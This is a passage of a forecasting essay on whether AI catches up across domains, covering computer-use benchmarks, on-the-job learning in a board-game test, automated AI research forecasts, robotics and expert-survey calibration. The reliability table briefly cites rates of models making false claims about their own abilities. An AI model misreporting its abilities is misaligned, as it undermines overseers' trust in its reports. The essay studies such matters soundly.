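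These figures come from two versions of the test. XLANG Lab, which runs OSWorld, fixed more than 300 problems in it, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. The human score predates the repairs, and people might do better on the repaired version. Epoch AI describes the tasks as simple, so a near-perfect score would mean a model can handle short jobs on a Linux computer, not that it can do an office worker's job.

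METR's formula gives an updated estimate of the time horizon for computer use. The median OSWorld task took people 112 seconds, or about 155 after METR's correction for tasks that people failed. With METR's assumed slope of 0.6, and if every task had the median length, a score of 42.5% would imply a horizon of 1.8 minutes, and 85% would imply 19 minutes. That is 3.4 doublings in a little over a year, or roughly one every four months, close to the pace METR had found for software. So computer use seems to have improved at about the same pace as software without catching up. METR warns that this method can be far off when the horizon is much longer or shorter than the benchmark's typical task, so the estimate is very rough.

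Models still do poorly on longer computer tasks. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) describes 108 workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 actions per task, compared with about 30 on the original OSWorld. A model with a 19-minute horizon should finish about 20% of 1.6-hour tasks. Epoch AI, which charts the share of tasks that models finish completely, calls the scores low even for the best models.

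Developers tend to quote the partial score, which is more flattering. It is the share of a task's checkpoints that a model passes, and tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. A model that passed each checkpoint 90% of the time, independently of the others, would have a partial score of 90% but finish only 6% of tasks (0.9²⁷). Real checkpoints are not independent, so the true completion rate would be higher. Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. It is not comparable with the 46.7% that Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives for GPT-5.5, which had only 150 steps per task.

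The way agents fail has also changed. *OSWorld2.0* reports that they now lose track of constraints, miss information that arrives mid-task, guess when they should ask the user, and skip checking their work. It attributes few failures to clicking or coding.

### General progress or practice with computers

Dedicated training clearly helped raise computer-use scores. In Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, which collects results from several sources, two small models built to operate computers, each with about 8 billion parameters, scored 46% and 52%. Gemini 3 Pro, a far more capable general model, scored 20.7%, and GPT-5.2 scored 8.6%. GPT-5.2's low score may partly reflect a test interface that suited it badly. But the small models could not have beaten Gemini 3 Pro by so much if only general capability mattered.

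The big developers also pay for this kind of practice. OpenAI writes that Astra combines its advances in computer use with "targeted training for professional environments".

Astra is a useful test because it improved so much on Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score. On OSWorld 2.0, the partial score rose only from 65.7% to 72.6%, although Astra needed about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. The general-factor view can explain the smaller gain if Sol had already passed the steep part of the curve. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, the score rose from 18.1% to 41.4%. So the advance helped with office work, but by very different amounts on the two tests.

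General skill probably matters more as tasks get longer. Small specialist models can learn where to click, but remembering a constraint for 300 steps is more like the habits that models transferred from one kind of work to another in the Surge AI experiments.

Forecasters made conflicting, checkable predictions about computer use. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that by the end of 2026 people could tell an AI to do their taxes. It would search their email and orders, chase missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses, and file the return. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel doubted this and gave even odds that AI would do a small business's taxes by 2028. He argued that models had no large body of recorded computer use to learn from, and that a model must work for a long time on each practice attempt at a two-hour task before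 anyone can score it.

Models mastered short tasks within a year despite Patel's argument, which has so far been more accurate about long tasks. The optimists' deadline is less than a month away and looks too early, since models that guess instead of asking are badly suited to deciding which purchases count as business expenses.

### Learning that lasts

Patel's main objection to short AGI timelines was that models do not get better at a job the way people do. He had spent more than 100 hours building tools to help produce his podcast, and he rated the models about five out of ten at tasks such as choosing clips. They often improved during a session after he rewrote a few paragraphs for them, but they had lost what they learned by its end.

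He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about it. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion from the test scores that Fourati later reanalysed, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage. METR's time horizons don't capture this weakness because they compare a model with someone like a new hire or an outside contractor, who knows little about the particular workplace. A model can therefore match a newcomer on day-long tasks and still fall behind a colleague who has been there for six months.

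Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December 2025, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he predicted that labs would probably release an early version of continual learning in 2026, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

Two replies to his June essay questioned the date and the diagnosis. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave even odds of a solution by the end of 2028, because automated research would speed up the search. Ryan Greenblatt argued that models already learn in something like the human way, by noticing what went well and adjusting. In his view, they are worse at judging their own work and need more examples for each lesson, but both weaknesses are matters of degree. If so, learning on the job would improve gradually, without needing a new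 mechanism.

### Learning a board game in 2026

Epoch AI built a test of this disagreement from Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game. A model plays the same opening section repeatedly and takes notes, and only its last games count toward its score. There are 21 objectives, and one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

Results from July 2026 supported Patel. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found that models did not improve over as many as 30 playthroughs, while an expert had reached 20 objectives. The models also explored little and kept choosing similar decks of cards, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest.

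The models had other problems besides memory. When Epoch AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they completed only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more. They also played carelessly, suffering 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Better notes could not have helped much if the models failed to act on them, which fits Greenblatt's view that other weaknesses often matter more than learning.

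The picture changed within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now measures learning separately from skill:

learning score = best of two games after eight practice games − best of two games without practice

In July, models' learning scores were about zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from practice in one setup, and other leading models had gained two to three.

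Astra's total score was even more striking, but it is harder to interpret. According to an October update from Epoch AI, Astra got a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, which the best human player had also used. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure broad learning, not the discovery of a single trick. That is reasonable for a benchmark, though at work, finding a trick that makes a job easy is a valuable kind of learning. Even without such tricks, a high total does not prove that a model learned during the test, since it may have started out better.

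The comparison with people is also incomplete. Epoch AI measured learning in the thirteen people who finished the study by comparing their first two games with their last two. The participants knew the first games didn't count, which may have exaggerated their improvement. Generality Labs, which audited the test, thought the setup made learning harder for models than necessary and suggested making them reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping good notes as part of the skill.

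### Whether notes count as a remedy

None of these models updated its weights as it played. They could only write notes and summarise their history, so people who think a mechanism is missing could say that the real problem remains.

However, Patel's 2032 forecast is about whether an AI video editor, after six months, understands the channel and its audience as well as a person would. Any mechanism that achieved this would count, including notes.

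His complaint was that summaries lose the reasons behind decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary left out why he had made it. OpenAI has since addressed this problem in its own programming tool, Codex, where Astra can keep notes that it doesn't repeatedly compress and can search earlier parts of its work for details that the notes omit. Astra is also better than Sol at using long histories, scoring 96.3% to Sol's 73.8% on a test of retrieving details from conversations of roughly 500,000 to a million tokens. Keeping earlier reasoning also raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

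Notes and long contexts work well for preventing forgotten facts and decisions, but the evidence that they can build skill is much weaker. Ten playthroughs of the board game would take a person 20 to 40 hours, or about one working week, and 18 playthroughs added little beyond ten. A person in a new job usually keeps improving for longer than that. Patel's prediction of an early version in 2026 looks roughly right, but the board game results give no reason yet to think that six months of notes would make an AI as good as an experienced editor.

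### The UK institute's list of limitations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked experts what still prevented AI from automating most mental work. It mainly chose experts who thought that scaling language models might be enough, so even optimists recognised these obstacles. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* describes six of them and suggests signs of progress to watch for. If each is read as a forecast that the obstacle would persist, the results by late 2026 were as follows.

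| Limitation | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to score | mostly holds | Mollick found Fable 5.2's first poetry course accurate but joyless |
| Tasks that take people a long time | weaker | models pass most checkpoints in 1.6-hour computer tasks but seldom finish everything |
| Complex environments | mostly holds | agents miss information that arrives during a task |
| Reliability | weaker | OpenAI's rate of false claims by a model about its own abilities fell from 12.2% to 4.2% |
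| Adaptability | weaker | practice now improves play at an unfamiliar game |
| Original insight | overtaken in mathematics | the Riemann hypothesis; closer prime numbers |

Besides the Riemann proof, the last row refers to a result that Astra helped show, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other. The previous best bound was 240, which a mathematician had recently lowered from 246. Most of the institute's experts had agreed that a lack of original insight was a major shortcoming, yet that item was the first to become outdated. Answers are easiest to check in mathematics, so the first item on the list may explain why the last one became outdated there before it did in other subjects.

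The institute was probably too cautious about long tasks. It cited a doubling time of seven months for task length, which implied month-long software tasks by 2030. METR's 2025 comparison put the recent doubling time at about four months. At that pace, task length would grow from 100 minutes in mid-2025 to a working month in late 2027.

### Which domains closed first

Models caught up first on short computer-use tasks, where they went from 12% to above the human score in about two years. Clock reading was second, with about half the gap to the human score closed in the latest results. Learning on the job was last, with no measurable gain from practice until the second half of 2026. Clock-reading scores rose faster per month than computer-use scores, but ClockBench appeared more than a year after OSWorld, so its scores don't cover the earlier period when models were making little progress.

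Someone who believes in domain bottlenecks could have predicted this order from how easily developers can give models practice in each domain and score the results. Developers can copy a website, let a model use it thousands of times, and check the results automatically. They can also generate pictures of clocks, but have less commercial reason to. Six months of learning in a particular office is hard to reproduce and slow to score.

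The general-factor view doesn't predict the order in which domains will catch up unless someone estimates each domain's threshold beforehand. It does predict that more capable models should be better at vision, and the clock results were a clear exception. Its best evidence here comes from learning from experience, the domain where people were most confident that a mechanism was missing. Scores rose while models still relied on written notes, and Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes. Targeted training on long games could also explain part of the rise.

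The order also shows that whether a domain involves a physical machine does not determine how long it lags. Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver before any model matched people at two-minute computer tasks, and models that have no machine to control still misread clocks. A household robot with excellent hands could therefore still lag because of what it cannot see or remember.

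## Whether AI that does research can remove the bottlenecks

In the indirect version of the general-factor view, a language model doesn't have to become good at laundry itself. AI researchers work out how to train the robot, and perhaps how to build it. The argument has three premises:

1. AI comes to match or beat human researchers.
2. Research is the main thing the lagging domain lacks.
3. Whatever else the domain needs, such as physical trials, data and factories, takes a few years at most.

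If all three are true, the domain catches up soon after AI can do research. Aschenbrenner accepts all three. People who think today's AI lacks a necessary mechanism, such as Marcus and LeCun, have a reason to doubt the first. Brooks and Goldberg could accept the first and still dispute the other two, because even a brilliant AI researcher would need touch data and robot recordings.

### Forecasts that depend on automated research

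The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence, far beyond the best human minds, within that year.

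Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes limits on AI progress, such as computing power, from limits on automation, such as the time it takes to build factories. In the AI 2027 scenario, smarter researchers ease the first kind of limit by using computing power more efficiently, but that doesn't make factories faster to build.

The group has since revised its dates several times. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

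The biggest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term roughly means that a company would rather have AIs do all its research than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. In November, the group also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

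None of these milestones requires a robot, so a forecaster has to add the delay in the third premise to get a date for robots. If AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, and Aschenbrenner's "few years" means two to four, capable robots would arrive between late 2029 and late 2031.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another scenario, describes household robots reaching a "Waymo-2025" phase of reliability and adoption between 2028 and 2030. In 2025 Waymo ran a dependable paid service in a handful of cities, so this means reliable robots in a small number of homes. They arrive before the takeoff, the period of very rapid AI progress that the title places in 2032. Their arrival would be poor evidence for the indirect argument, because ordinary robotics research would have been enough to produce them.

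Other writers forecast speeds instead of dates. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses an "industrial explosion", the subject of a 2025 report that Davidson co-wrote for the research group Forethought. In the first of its three phases, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots and factories build more of themselves, and in the third, machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill consider the case for output eventually doubling every week. The first phase doesn't need dexterous robots because people do the manual work, so a manufacturing boom would not by itself show that AI had solved dexterity.

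Using data on US industry, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, more conservatively estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. This assumes that robots capable of the physical work already exist, so the estimate covers how fast they could multiply but not when someone will invent them.

### How close AI is to matching researchers

The November revision rested mostly on one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert these estimates to a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large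 by November.

METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That conclusion is about research at an AI company, where most experiments run on computers. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

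METR also tests publicly available models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the skills models need for AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight.

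Models do worse when the work calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Early results from another test, InnovationEval, indicate that AI cannot yet automate AI R&D (Owen, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026).

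The most relevant study for robotics measures how well models choose experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code and ran them, so programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, at least two per problem, and the best human attempt became the standard:

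multiplier = computing the expert needed / computing the model needed for the same score

A model that needs 10 hours to match what an expert achieved in 20 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

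Their final scores improved much more slowly. Measured against the expert's result, and ignoring how much computing the model used, they doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The final score may matter more for laundry robots, because human researchers haven't yet built a good one, and an AI that reaches their level sooner still has to go beyond it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results. The first premise is therefore close to true for such research, but much less certain where results are slow or hard to judge. Robotics includes both kinds of research. A program can tell within seconds whether a simulated gripper lifted a block, but learning whether a new robotic hand wears out may take months.

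### AI as a robotics engineer

Some evidence supports the second premise. *Beyond Data Scaling* found that better training methods can improve robots. AI can also supply some of the ideas, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote itself notes and helper programs for simulated robot tasks.

In August 2025, Anthropic tested AI's engineering skill on a real robot. It split eight of its researchers, none of them a robotics expert, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the team without it. Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the job alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

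Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, these were the total times:

| | Time | Compared with Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Team without Claude | 361 minutes | 37.7 times as long |
| Team with Claude | 181 minutes | 18.9 times as long |
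| Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds | |

Opus 4.7 connected to the camera and the laser sensor, found the ball in the images, and wrote about a tenth as much code as the team with Claude. Much of that code worked the first time. Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so this is a good example of general progress helping in a lagging domain.

But Opus 4.7 did not fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but it controlled the push too poorly to get it there. The human teams had not managed to program this either, although people steering by hand could do it after some practice. A researcher with more robotics experience than the volunteers then wrote a program that worked. This is the only task for which Anthropic reports a result from someone with more expertise.

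The tasks Opus 4.7 finished were mostly software work on a robot that already knew how to walk. Ilie and colleagues note that none of them involved the harder, low-level parts of control, such as training a policy that moves the joints. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that AI can take over the engineering around a robot, but only weak evidence that it can do the research laundry robots still need. Ilie and colleagues think current models would very likely succeed at fetching with more time and better supporting software.

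### What faster thinking leaves untouched

Suppose a robotics project takes 12 months, half of it spent on thinking and programming and half on physical trials. If AI does the first half s times as fast and chooses trials so well that it needs only 1/m as many, the project takes:

new time = 6/s + 6/m months

| | s | m | Months | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster thinking | 10 | 1 | 6.6 | 1.8 times |
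| Much faster thinking | 100 | 1 | 6.1 | 2.0 times |
| Faster thinking and better trials | 10 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 times |

The even split is invented, and 2.3 is Opus 5.5's result on problems with no physical trials. But the example shows why having a huge number of AI researchers could matter less than choosing experiments well. In it, making the thinking another ten times faster saves only about 16 days, while choosing better trials saves more than three months.

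A company could also buy more robots and run trials side by side, which works well for measuring reliability. Demonstrating a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 attempts. If each attempt is an hour-long load of laundry, one robot would need 3.4 years, but 100 robots would need less than two weeks. Parallel trials work less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Jaffe and Sherburn make the same point about chips: a longer run allows more rounds of learning, whereas a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

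Testing for wear also takes time. A robotic hand that must last three years of eight-hour days has to survive 8,760 hours of use, or a full year of nonstop testing. Engineers can sometimes shorten the test by using heavier loads, but they need to know that those loads cause the same damage as ordinary use.

Defenders of the indirect argument can reasonably reply that research can reduce the physical work needed. If AI researchers solved either of Goldberg's grand challenges, in simulation or in learning from video, they could replace a lot of robot time with computing. Checking a simulator's accuracy would still require real trials, but far fewer than training a robot without one. An algorithm that learned from as little practice as a person does would also reduce the need for data.

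Manufacturing is a separate limit. Humanoid robots need high-precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, the supply of these gears currently caps humanoid production at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. Epoch AI expects the cap to rise, but output can't grow much faster than its present trend until new factories open. At 500,000 a year, supplying a tenth of US households would take about 26 years. Even if output doubled every year from today's level, as Binder's economy would, reaching the cap would take about five years.

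A shortage of gears limits how many homes get a robot, but the laundry test requires only one robot. The shortage therefore would not explain an AI researcher's failure to produce a robot that passes.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an essay in which JS Denain and Anson Ho argue more broadly that predictions of nanotechnology or giant solar collectors around the sun often rest only on AI becoming more capable, with no serious analysis of how hard these things are to build. This objection is weaker for laundry robots, because people do laundry with ordinary hands and eyes, and robots already do parts of it. But Denain and Ho propose working through the engineering with explicit assumptions about what AI can do, and that would help here too. Aschenbrenner's "few years" would be easier to judge if it came with estimates for the trials, data and robot hands required.

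### What should be visible by the end of 2027

Even if Lifland and colleagues are right, a superhuman AI researcher might not arrive until December 2027. The absence of a good laundry robot by then would therefore count for little. If the indirect argument is right, earlier signs should appear in robotics research:

- **Better choice of physical experiments.** In a contest like TasteVal, but with a budget of robot hours, an AI matches the best human roboticist's success rate in half the robot time.
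- **Low-level control.** Given only a robot and a prompt, an AI writes or trains a controller that returns the beach ball in nine of ten attempts. Anthropic already expects something close to this, so failure would be more informative than success.
- **More learning from the same data.** With the robot and its recordings unchanged, a training method that AI mostly designed cuts the practice needed for a new task from about an hour, as with GEN-1, to a few minutes.

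Any of these would count only if the developers disclosed how much of the work people did. Robot sales and factory output would not be good substitutes, since they could rise without any improvement in skill.

If AI surpasses human researchers early in 2027, fulfilling the first premise, but robots are learning no faster by December, the second premise will look doubtful or the third will need to allow for a longer delay. If AI has not surpassed human researchers by December, the November forecast will have failed, but the argument about robots will remain untested.

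## How experts' forecasts erred on mental and physical tasks

Elon Musk expected useful robots too early, while traders in betting markets expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine years too late. These examples suggest that people overestimate AI at physical work and underestimate it at mental work. But the contrast may only reflect who was forecasting, since Musk, unlike the traders, sells robots. It would be fairer to survey the same group about both kinds of task on the same date.

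AI Impacts, a research group, ran such surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, which covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. Respondents estimated when tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Each person answered for about four of the 39 tasks, which gave roughly 250 answers per task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues turned each person's answers into a probability curve, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The 2022 survey was nearly identical but had 738 respondents, according to the later journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

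Only 15% of the people contacted in 2023 replied, and expertise in AI research doesn't make someone an expert in forecasting or robot hardware. But these weaknesses apply to forecasts about both mental and physical tasks.

### Eight tasks and their outcomes

The years from the 2022 survey are medians given by the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Task | Survey | Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Error |
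|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a famous open mathematics problem without further human input | 2023 | 2050 | AI proofs settled two, with people involved | too late |
| Routinely find and prove theorems worthy of top journals, unaided | 2023 | 2045 | done in some cases; "routinely" and "unaided" are arguable | probably too late |
| Match a novice at any new computer game within ten minutes of play | 2022 | 2032 | usually beats the typical person at unfamiliar turn-based games | probably too late |
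| Write a high-grade school history essay | 2022 | 2025 | done by 2023 | too late |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 2022 | 2027 | no robot known to match both quality and speed | open |
| Build any LEGO set with general-purpose hardware | 2022 | 2027 | probably not yet feasible | open |
| Beat the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets on two legs | 2022 | 2032 | a humanoid has beaten Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres | probably too late |
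| Install the wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | probably not yet feasible | open |

Some of the verdicts on physical tasks are inferences. Gobano's towel-folding robot is still slower than a person. A large LEGO set needs hundreds of precise insertions, and robots still often fail at a single one. The sprint record doesn't prove that a robot could keep going for 50 times the distance, but the forecast will have been too pessimistic if engineers build one that can before 2032.

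None of the four physical dates has passed, so no physical forecast in these two surveys has clearly proved too early yet. But the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey were clearly too early on laundry folding, which they expected by about 2021. They expected LEGO and the 5 km race by 2026. In 2022, laundry folding was still forecast to be about five years away and the race ten. Over the same period, the forecast for matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition moved from 2051 to 2027.

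The forecasters' clearest mistake was the order in which they expected AI to master tasks. In 2023, researchers expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a problem such as the Riemann hypothesis. When Grace and colleagues asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could fully take over, the most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. No manual trade was in the top five. AI has since progressed further in mathematics than in house wiring, and that will remain true even if robots meet every date in the table.

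### The Riemann proof and its human guide

The Riemann hypothesis is about where the zeta function equals zero. Those positions determine how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from a simple estimate. The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar reward.

In August 2026 Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but found a new result while trying. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Claude raised the best lower bound on a closely related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write this up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work. Nobody had asked Claude for that theorem, so this is good evidence on the table's second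 task.

Anthropic did not expect the techniques behind the August result to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Three months later, Alpöge announced one. He wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude". Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that the proof filled more than 250,000 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

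A professional number theorist therefore helped choose the approach. The survey question specified a solution "without more input from humans", so this proof does not count under a strict reading. The proof also does not show whether Claude would have succeeded with guidance from someone less expert.

OpenAI's September proof on another Millennium problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion, may come closer to the survey's standard. Scientific American reports that an internal OpenAI model proved that the equations sometimes "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had tackled the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. The dispute affects scoring as well as credit, because a model that starts from a person's key idea has had human input.

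Even someone who rejects both proofs should doubt the 2050 forecast. It would be right only if AI needed another 24 years to take over what the mathematicians contributed.

### Expert panels and prediction sites

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts. In 2025 it asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. One quarter of the experts said 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). A common penalty for such forecasts is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens. If the 2026 proofs satisfy the panel's wording, the penalties are:

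(1 − 0.81)² = 0.04 and (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49

Answering 50% would have earned 0.25, so the sceptical quarter did worse than someone with no opinion.

The institute's experts also gave even odds that AI would score 55% on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a mathematics test, by 2027, and 75% by 2030. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about whether these reasoning skills will carry over beyond mathematics and programming.

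On Metaculus, a site that scores its users' forecasts, the median forecast for the first ARC puzzles was about 18 months too late. In an analysis Alexander cites, forecasts on 56 resolved Metaculus questions about AI beat a simple rule based on past frequencies, but by a smaller margin than on all 1,373 questions it covered (0.88 against 1.25 on its scoring scale). The analysis does not separate mental tasks from physical ones.

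One of the site's most popular AI questions combines mental and physical tasks. To count, a system must answer expert-level questions, pass programming interviews and assemble a LEGO set. If AI meets the first two conditions years before the third, the question will record only the later date.

The Millennium and ARC forecasts both underestimated AI, but they are about mental work, so they cannot show whether the same forecasters expect too much of robots.

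### Do the errors run in opposite directions?

Since 2022, AI has done many mental tasks sooner than experts expected. In 2023, Alexander graded the 2022 survey and found that AI had already done nine of its 32 tasks, all mental and all earlier than forecast. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, could do five of them. Respondents had expected those five to take four to ten years.

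Some of that pattern was unavoidable because the earliest forecast date in the survey was 2024, so in 2023 a task could be early or unfinished but not late. The same is true of most tasks in the table above. The size of the errors is better evidence. Respondents had given eight of the nine tasks less than a 10% chance of being completed so early. If the 32 forecasts had been well calibrated, we would expect about three tasks to come that early.

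Some respondents also seem not to have known what AI could already do. They forecast that it would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although a program had beaten poker champions in 2019.

The 2016 survey does not fit the pattern. By 2023, six of its forecasts had proved too early and six too late. Most of the tasks that AI had failed to do by the forecast dates were mental, including telephone banking and the video games StarCraft and Angry Birds. Some of the later surveys' forecasts for mental tasks could also prove too early. For example, AI Impacts gives a date of about 2030 for AI to write a novel good enough to become a New York Times bestseller, but a computer cannot check a novel as it checks a proof.

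Only one forecast, made in 2016 about laundry, suggests that physical forecasts err in the opposite direction from mental ones. The running forecast probably erred in the same direction as the mental ones. Running is also the physical skill that robots can practise most easily in simulation, so "physical" may be too broad a category. If each error on the four mental tasks in the table were equally likely to go either way, all four would agree by chance one time in eight. Two of those tasks are also about mathematics, so the errors are hardly independent.

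Wording affects the verdicts in several ways:

- **Feasible or demonstrated.** A successful demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one doesn't prove the opposite. A wealthy laboratory might be able to build a LEGO robot within a year and simply have no reason to. This makes physical forecasts look too early more often than they are.
- **The human standard.** Alexander's table shortens the laundry task to folding "as well as the best humans", while the survey specifies an ordinary shop employee. A robot could meet the second standard years before the first.
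- **The form of the question.** Half the respondents gave a year for each probability, and half gave a probability for each year. When asked about AI that outperforms people at every task, the first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's 34.
- **The method of averaging.** Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves both require judgment.

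These effects could easily reverse a verdict on the laundry forecast, which falls within about a year of the present. They are too small to explain the error on the open mathematics problem, a milestone that experts placed 27 years away and AI reached, with help, in three.

### A household forecast, worked through

Suppose someone forecasts that, by the end of 2028, a robot will be able to tidy homes it has never entered, with no remote operator. To succeed in a home, it must put 20 misplaced objects where they belong, and it must succeed in nine homes out of ten. If mistakes are independent, it must place each object correctly 99.5% of the time, since 0.995²⁰ is 0.90.

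GPT-6 Astra placed rigid objects correctly in 17 of 18 trials on real robots. At that rate, it would finish 32% of the homes. But real homes also contain clothes, closed drawers and things under beds, so the calculation uses a success rate of 10% for today.

On the curve from the earlier example, which assumes a steepness of 0.2, going from 10% to 90% takes a rise of 22 points. The two views differ on which quantity has to rise by that much.

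| | General-factor view | Domain-bottleneck view |
|---|---|---|
| What has to rise | general capability | the robot's own inputs |
| Points gained per year (assumed) | 15 | 3 |
| Estimated time needed | 1.5 years | 7.3 years |
| Chance by the end of 2028 | 69% | 3.4% |
| Weight (assumed) | 40% | 60% |

The chances depend on one more assumption, that the true time has about two chances in three of being between half and twice the estimate. Just over two years remain. The weights are a judgment too, and lean towards the bottleneck view because the most reliable robots had trained on huge collections of physical work. Together, the numbers give:

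0.4 × 69% + 0.6 × 3.4% ≈ 30%

This is the chance that a robot could pass the trial, whether or not anyone runs it and publishes the result. A forecaster who sees a 20% chance that nobody will run and publish the trial would lower the estimate to 24%.

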